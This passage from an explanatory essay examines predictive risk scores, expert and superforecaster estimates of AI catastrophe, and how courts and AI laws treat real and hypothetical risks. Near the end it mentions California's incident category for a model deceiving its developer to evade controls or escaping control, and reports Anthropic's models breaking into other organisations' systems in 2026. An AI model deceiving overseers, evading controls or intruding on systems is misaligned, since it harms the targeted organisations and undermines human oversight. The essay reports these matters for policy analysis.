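Wang and colleagues think such failures are built into the method. The examples above illustrate four of their seven objections: the stand-in may differ from the outcome, the training data may not match the place where an authority uses the tool, errors may affect some groups more than others, and people may have no real way to appeal.

Another objection is that an accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that two students will drop out, but extra teaching will help the one who is failing and not the one who is moving to another city. People can also adapt to a score. The COMPAS questionnaire includes the statement that some people need a beating to "send them a clear message", and defendants can easily guess that it is safer to disagree.

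The remaining objection is that human lives are hard to predict. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the predicted outcome above a random person who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Colorado tool scores 0.76 and Allegheny's scored 0.72. Accuracy can also fall in practice. The health software company Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but outside researchers later measured 0.63.

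Wang and colleagues looked for all seven problems in eight widely used tools and found at least partial evidence of every problem in every tool. They conclude that developers should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it, rather than campaigners having to prove that it does harm. In the version published in 2024, they say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise.

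This list of what can go wrong is persuasive, but some of the partial evidence concerns similar tools or comes from Wang and colleagues' own reasoning. Finding a flaw in a tool also doesn't show that people would be better off without it, because somebody would still have to decide which families to visit.

### Whether human judgment is worse

Defenders of risk scores reply that people decide badly without them, since judges and caseworkers can be biased and treat similar cases differently. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if an algorithm made American judges' decisions about detention before trial. They found that crime by released defendants could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime.

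These figures assume that every judge follows the algorithm's recommendations, but in practice judges respond differently. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, so white defendants benefited more. The tools that authorities buy may also be worse than the ones researchers build. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that COMPAS, which used 137 pieces of information about each defendant, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula that used two pieces of information did almost as well.

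That result weakens the case for COMPAS, but it gives no reason to trust unaided judgment more. It favours simple published rules, which a defendant can understand and challenge. Wang and colleagues recommend such rules as an alternative, along with partial lotteries, in which an authority chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery may suit college places, but it would be a strange way to decide which children to protect.

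The Colorado trial is the most useful evidence here because it compared teams that had risk scores with teams that did not. Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, under assumptions that favoured it. The teams with scores did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The trial therefore supports giving scores to well-informed people who are free to ignore them. It gives little support to automatic decisions and none to using scores to detain defendants.

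Wang and colleagues are right that more severe actions should require more proof. Allegheny County uses a second model, Hello Baby, to help decide which families with newborns to offer support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) argues that this model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful, whereas a mistake by the screening tool could contribute to separating a family or leave a child in danger.

### When acting on a forecast hides whether it was right

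If an authority cuts off the benefits of everyone its model flags for fraud, the 990 people wrongly flagged in the earlier example suffer a real harm. By contrast, an insurer who overestimates the risk of a hurricane does not damage any houses. The harm to people wrongly flagged may be hard to find in official records, because officials will have recorded them as suspects rather than victims.

Acting on a score can also change the outcome it forecast. Suppose that the authority visits all 1,070 flagged people and that its help prevents half of the 80 true cases. Only 40 people, or 3.7%, will then do what the tool predicted, so the tool will look half as accurate as it was. If the visits instead prevent no cases and push 5% of the other 990 people, about 50, into doing it, the total will rise to about 130, or 12%, and the tool will look more accurate because the visits caused harm. Wang and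 colleagues mention real ways for this to happen: higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a higher interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default.

Developers who retrain a model on such records can build the mistake into it. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of being readmitted, because doctors had sent them to intensive care, where better treatment had reduced their risk. A hospital that relied on the model might have stopped giving them that care.

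The Colorado researchers largely avoided this problem by hiding the scores of randomly chosen families and measuring harm through hospital records. Courts cannot easily do the same, because they would have to release some people they believed were dangerous. Courts can learn something from defendants near the threshold, whom some judges detain and others release. But if every judge detains the defendants with the highest scores, nobody will find out how many of them would have reoffended.

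## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by experts and forecasters

Researchers can count how often a risk score was wrong because it is applied to thousands of families or defendants. No AI catastrophe has happened, so they can't check forecasts of one this way, and most published probabilities come from asking people what they think.

### Surveys, panels and tournaments

The simplest method is a survey, in which many people answer the same question once, on their own. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again, usually over several rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most famous person on the panel.

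In a forecasting tournament, the organisers set questions with a deadline and a clear test of what counts as "yes", then score the forecasts against what happened. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

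A good score requires what *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls calibration and resolution. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. People who consistently do better than others in tournaments are called superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions have to be narrow and well defined, which real problems seldom are.

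Organisers can't wait until 2100 to score a forecast about 2100. Some instead use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will answer. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but it measures how well they predict each other's answers, which could all be wrong.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

A widely quoted 5% estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024). The median answer was 5% among the 1,321 people asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another 661 people were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. But the second event is only one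 way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the difference shows how rough the estimates are.

A minority gave much higher figures than the rest, which raised the mean answer to the first question to 16.2%. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. The audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered nearly the same question, and their median answer was around 50%.

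It is also unclear who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues' respondents tended to give higher estimates if they had thought more about AI risk. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them.

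O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that surveys should not ask for probabilities because such questions hide the diversity and uncertainty of scientists' views. Their summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. They present this result as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks receive. It is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't conflict with the 5% median, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about fraud that is already happening.

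### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive), while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

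Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they ran little risk of embarrassment on questions about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

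Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap between experts and superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried. On the other hand, the superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and many knew little about AI.

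The form of the question can matter even more than the choice of people. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a survey of 912 college graduates that the institute ran alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which lowered the median. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably be less affected, but even a thousandth of that effect would greatly change their answers.

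### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly polls experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from May and June 2026. Experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about this smaller kind of disaster, so they are not more optimistic about everything to do with AI.

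The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered separately for slow AI progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

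| Estimate | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no end date | 5% (median) |
| Persuasion tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% and 0.38% (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% and 70% (medians) |
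| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Delphi study | 272 experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar, from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Combining the 2% and 10% into a single forecast requires a probability for each speed of progress. Someone who accepted both figures and gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress the remaining 70%, ignoring speeds in between, would forecast (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 4.4%.

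An earlier wave of the panel did not supply the missing probability, although the Forecasting Research Institute first reported its result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will say this and equally certain that those people will be wrong, so the prediction is not a probability of rapid progress.

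The Delphi study in the last row of the table is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. With practical safeguards in place, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

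These figures are very high. If the risks were independent, with a 10% chance for each of 18 and a 5% chance for each of the other six, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89%. The combined probability is probably lower because the categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The definition of catastrophe is also loose, because it treats a loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. An expert who pictured an expensive cyberattack was therefore judging a much more likely event than one who pictured a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that the results summarise what experts believe, not how often such events will happen.

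### How averaging changes the answer

Saeri and colleagues reported means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. When estimates differ by factors of hundreds, this choice can matter as much as anything the forecasters know. Suppose that three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 1% and 30%. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by three:

(0.01% + 1% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 10.3%

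The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.3)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67%

The first result is about 15 times the second. The two means also respond to different people, as small changes to the example show.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Lowest falls to one in a million | 10.3% | 1% | 0.14% |
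| Highest rises to 60% | 20.3% | 1% | 0.84% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person's estimate, so the sceptic could cut theirs a hundredfold without visibly changing the mean. The sceptic's estimate affects the geometric mean much more, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. In the 2022 tournament, seven people put the probability of extinction caused by AI at zero.

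The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three people has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. As in the formula for the chance that a calculation is wrong, a small chance of a high risk can dominate the total. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are estimating the same number and tend to be wrong by some factor in either direction. It is hard to know which description fits AI catastrophe, so anyone who publishes an average should also publish the spread of answers.

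### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates of extinction risk, though they don't object to forecasting as research. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they can examine. They see three ways to justify a probability and think all three fail here.

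The first method is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, such as drivers of the same age in the same city. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

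Even a long record may not help forecast an event far outside it. titotal describes a database of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the death of every human gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. If the trend line curved very slightly downwards, the chance could be a thousand times lower, and the data are consistent with such a curve.

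A probability can also come from a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. AI catastrophe depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

That leaves the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record gives little reason to trust it here, because a record on elections shows little about skill at forecasting extinction, and exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from their Brier scores, with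 95% confidence, which forecaster is better.

The calculation is correct, but the figure of a trillion depends heavily on giving the two forecasters different questions, because luck then affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. The 3/*n* rule gives a similar result. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, none of which happens, has probably exaggerated the risk. So researchers can detect inflated small risks if they have enough rare events to ask about. But they can't assemble hundreds of separate AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about forecasts of AI catastrophe.

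Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some people in AI safety may state a high probability to show commitment to the cause. These suspicions are reasonable, although someone who thinks AI is dangerous might equally avoid the field. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons for underestimates, but they leave these aside because they think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict AI.

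### Replies from forecasters and readers

Molly Hickman, who helped run the 2022 tournament and later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people can't avoid forecasting. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, since the word may mean 5% to one reader and one in a million to another. A number makes disagreements easier to see, and people can revise it when they learn more.

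Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. Over the same weeks, newspapers published confident articles on both sides. A government could have used the rising forecast even though nobody agreed on the right reference class for such a war.

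Hickman is right that a number is clearer than an adjective, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. But the Ukraine forecast had advantages that a forecast of extinction lacks. Forecasters could watch troops gather on the border, and everyone would know the outcome within a year. One success is also little evidence of calibration. The example supports forecasting wars a few months ahead, but it doesn't justify treating a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 as a measurement.

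A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects instead that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can assume it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. The objection succeeds against that claim, but it doesn't support the numerical estimates, because ignorance about a risk is no reason to accept someone's estimate of 10%. The essay's burden of proof doesn't settle how large the danger is either, since it only determines who has to justify a law.

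Another reader points out that a government can't learn what its own actions would achieve from a single probability of doom, because the figure already includes a guess about how people will respond. If astronomers expected governments to deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would forecast almost no deaths from asteroids, but cancelling the deflection programme on that basis would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for estimates with and without safeguards. The difference between the two is more useful to a government than either figure alone, though it still depends on the same experts' judgment.

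The reference class objection is also weaker for smaller events. Cyberattacks and software failures have already caused large losses, so forecasters have some past cases to draw on when estimating the probability of an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. They can revise that estimate as such losses grow, and by 2050 it will be clear whether the event happened.

### Where forecasters have shown skill

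The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results from the 2022 tournament, covering the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change or that trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

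Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

The tournament gives limited support for the view that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Among the superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament ended, the median tournament forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, their median was 1% on the assumption that AI able to fully replace human labour would arrive by 2070. So a sceptic who had underestimated the speed of progress should raise their estimate, but this alone would not bring them to the experts' 6% for the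 same case. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement.

Later forecasts of AI progress have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a hard programming test on which the median expert expected AI to score 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

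AI systems have become good forecasters. In Metaculus's 2026 results, they nearly matched professional forecasters, who had been clearly ahead in spring 2025. Both groups have shown skill on questions that Metaculus can settle within months, but neither has shown skill at estimating the chance of extinction by 2100. If an AI system with an excellent record put that chance at 4%, its record would be little reason to believe the estimate.

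AI forecasters could still help test how accurate small probabilities are. Unlike a human panel, they can cheaply answer thousands of questions, including the many hundreds about rare events that such a test requires. Researchers could then check whether events that an AI system rates at 1% happen about 1% of the time or closer to 0.01%. A good result would show that the system estimates small probabilities well, but it would not provide the missing evidence about what advanced AI will do.

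## How laws and courts treat each kind of risk

A company that loses money because of a safety measure can ask a court whether the government had enough evidence to impose it. So judges had to decide, long before anyone regulated AI, how much evidence a government needs before it may act on a feared harm.

### The antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers in the European Union used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed because the animals grew faster and ate less. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, in which member governments adopt laws, banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug and that the resistance would spread to people, notably through food, although nobody had proved that this was happening. Such resistance might leave doctors unable to treat some dangerous infections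 with virginiamycin or related antibiotics.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark had already banned virginiamycin based on a report from its veterinary laboratory. But the laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use antibiotics of that class. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition also saw no immediate risk in Denmark, and said nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence of such transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

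Pfizer sued, arguing that the Council was pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk". In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge reasoned that nobody could rule out an increase in resistance and that the consequences would be very serious. This reasoning comes close to what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument.

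The final judgment in *Pfizer v Council*, from the EU's Court of First Instance in September 2002, set a stricter test. EU bodies may act before a danger's reality and seriousness are fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on "mere conjecture". They must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the science and the time available allow. The court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), calls a risk that passes this test a "real risk". The phrase is confusing because such a risk need not have harmed anyone. In effect, the court divided hypothetical risks into those with scientific support and those without.

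The court upheld the ban because it put virginiamycin in the first group. The Council could rely on several studies, and international bodies such as the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice. The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court also gave weight to resistance being virtually irreversible, and accepted that an antibiotic is worth protecting even if doctors seldom use it. It would have overturned the Council's conclusion only for a manifest error.

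Segnana approves of this approach because deciding how much risk a society should accept is a job for politicians rather than scientists. That seems right, but it makes the test fairly easy to pass. The court described risk in terms of probability, yet nobody had a figure for it. In a parallel case, the court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, based on evidence about similar drugs, although the committee had given no opinion on it. Governments can still fail the test, as Denmark did in 2003. The EU's highest court ruled against it because it had kept vitamin-enriched foods off the market unless Danes needed the extra vitamins, without showing that each product was dangerous.

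### Benzene and "significant risk"

The best-known American ruling on this question concerns benzene, a liquid used in refineries, chemical plants and rubber factories. Heavy exposure to its vapour causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules, lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, and relied instead on a general policy of presuming that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and setting the limit as low as industry could manage.

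The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens's lead opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) held that before lowering a limit, OSHA must find that the existing one leaves workers at "significant risk". OSHA itself estimated that the change would require about $266 million of new equipment and reduce the exposure of only 35,000 workers.

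Stevens explained what "significant" might mean in a passage that only two other justices joined. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well take action. OSHA would have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to wait for deaths before acting.

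By that standard, the benzene risk was not obviously small. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or one death a year for every 90,000. Over a working life of 45 years, each worker's risk would be 45/90,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. OSHA could have accepted the estimate and argued that 1 in 2,000 was significant. Instead it rejected the estimate and said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, which left the court without the finding it wanted. The demand for better evidence kept the old limit in place for nine more years, until OSHA adopted the same new limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk.

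The justices disagreed about how much the law required. Justice Marshall, dissenting, accused the lead opinion of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, did not think that OSHA had to put a number on every risk. The decision also did not require safety rules to be set by calculating expected value. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that OSHA had set without weighing its benefits against its costs.

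Stevens also suggested that if OSHA was unsure about the danger below its limit, it could require monitoring and medical tests, and lower the limit later if the results justified it. The government faced this situation with dust in cottonseed oil mills. A brief from the US Department of Justice explains that officials found too little evidence of a significant risk there to justify lower exposure limits. The medical experts still all recommended regular checks, partly to protect especially sensitive workers and partly to collect the missing evidence.

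The antibiotic ban might well have failed the *Benzene* test, because the EU's own committee had found the evidence insufficient. The benzene limit would probably have passed the *Pfizer* test, because OSHA could point to deaths at higher exposures. American law is not always less cautious than EU law, however. *Benzene* interprets one statute, and others put the burden of proof on the company. *Regulating the Risks of AI*, by the law professor Margot Kaminski, gives the example of medicines, which nobody may sell in the United States until the regulator considers them safe enough.

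### What a private claimant must show

A private person who sues in an American federal court faces a stricter test than a regulator does. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required the claimant to have an injury that is "actual or imminent" rather than "conjectural" or "hypothetical". Without such an injury, a federal court will not consider whether the defendant broke the law.

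In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners sued because they feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The majority listed five things that would have to occur for this to happen, including that the government would choose their contacts as targets and succeed in intercepting a conversation in which they took part. The court dismissed the case because this chain was too speculative. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the government had the motive and the ability to intercept such conversations and was very likely to do so.

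A chain of five steps can be probable or very improbable depending on how likely each step is, so counting the steps can't settle that disagreement. The claimants also couldn't offer a record of the surveillance in place of the argument, because the surveillance was secret.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to the problems that AI causes. TransUnion, a credit agency, compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court let those people claim damages but not the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company, because the risk that TransUnion would send a false report later was not enough. The court added that someone facing an imminent and substantial risk may still ask a judge to order the company to stop.

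Someone wrongly flagged by a risk score may have no claim for damages in federal court until somebody uses the flag. This protects companies from paying for harm that never occurs, but people may have to find out how an organisation has used their score, which is often difficult.

### When "may" misleads investors

Investors' lawsuits raise the opposite problem, in which a company warns that a harm could happen when it already has. Such a warning can be a half-truth, and American law forbids companies to mislead investors with half-truths about important facts.

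In March 2018 Google discovered that a software fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts to outside developers. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such problems could occur. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports, because a warning that something could happen may mislead people if it has already happened. The court did not decide whether Alphabet had committed fraud, and Alphabet settled the case in 2024 for $350 million.

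The Ninth Circuit went further in the Facebook case. By the end of 2015 Facebook knew that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that misuse of data "could" harm its business. It argued that this warning was true because the business had not yet suffered. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the investors' claim proceed, holding that presenting the misuse itself as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case without deciding it, which left the ruling in force in nine western states, including California, where many AI companies are based. Facebook had paid $100 million in 2019 to settle similar charges from the SEC.

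Companies object that everyone understands a list of risks to be about the future. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, took roughly that view in 2015. The objection has some force for routine events, since nobody would be surprised to learn that a company that warns of chatbot errors has already had some. It is much weaker when the company knows of a specific and serious event, because an investor who reads that such an event "could" happen will assume that it hasn't.

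In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a company's silence unless that silence makes something the company did say misleading. A company that never mentions an AI risk may therefore be safer from these lawsuits than one that gives an outdated warning. In half of the 1,901 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings, the company had never disclosed that type of risk, so investors would have had no warning to challenge. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out a risk it was required to disclose.

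### How the EU's AI Act sorts systems

The EU's AI Act defines risk predictively, based on probability and severity, but the legislators did not calculate probabilities when they sorted AI systems into levels of risk. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the resulting levels. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, such as software for hiring, border control or access to education. Some other systems need only meet transparency rules, and the rest face no new duties. Hiring software is high-risk because of what employers use it for, even if a particular product seldom makes mistakes.

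The Act then requires providers of high-risk systems to identify possible harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate them for both the intended use and misuse they could reasonably foresee. Like Zanotti and colleagues, Fry doubts that such estimates are always possible.

The European Commission can also add new high-risk uses. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) lists factors the Commission would have to consider under the original proposal, including whether a system had already caused harm or raised significant concerns about harm, how many people it might affect, and whether those people could reverse the outcome. The Commission could therefore consider both documented harms and well-founded worries in the same decision without converting them into a single number.

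### Three kinds of duty for the most capable models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU and several American states combine three kinds of duty, each based mainly on a different conception of risk.

| Kind of duty | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Main conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Predictive |
| Scenario assessment | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" | Hypothetical |
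| Incident report | "Serious incidents", without undue delay | "Critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days | Real |

A compute threshold is a very crude way to predict risk, and under the EU's law, crossing it creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's law has no such exceptions, but it reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

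California's definition of catastrophic risk is essentially a list of scenarios. A developer has to consider foreseeable and material risks that its model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, also work through scenarios, which cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

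Neither law requires an estimated probability for each scenario. This is sensible because so little is known about those probabilities, but someone still has to decide when a risk is too high. In *Pfizer* the court left that decision to public authorities, while California's law leaves it largely to developers, who set and publish their own thresholds. The duties are much lighter than a ban, so legislators had less need to show that the scenarios were likely.

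Incident reports cover events that have already happened, but legal definitions determine which events count. Three of California's four types of critical safety incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

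These definitions leave a large gap. When Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, no one reported deaths, injuries or damage approaching $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. So the break-ins were probably not critical safety incidents under California's law, although they revealed more about how the models behave than many harmful accidents would have. The EU's definition has a lower threshold, since it includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it may still not cover every break-in.

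Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also combines published safety plans with incident reports, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to California's law and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company did the assessments it promised, but will have no better evidence than the company about how likely a catastrophe is.

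### The European inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

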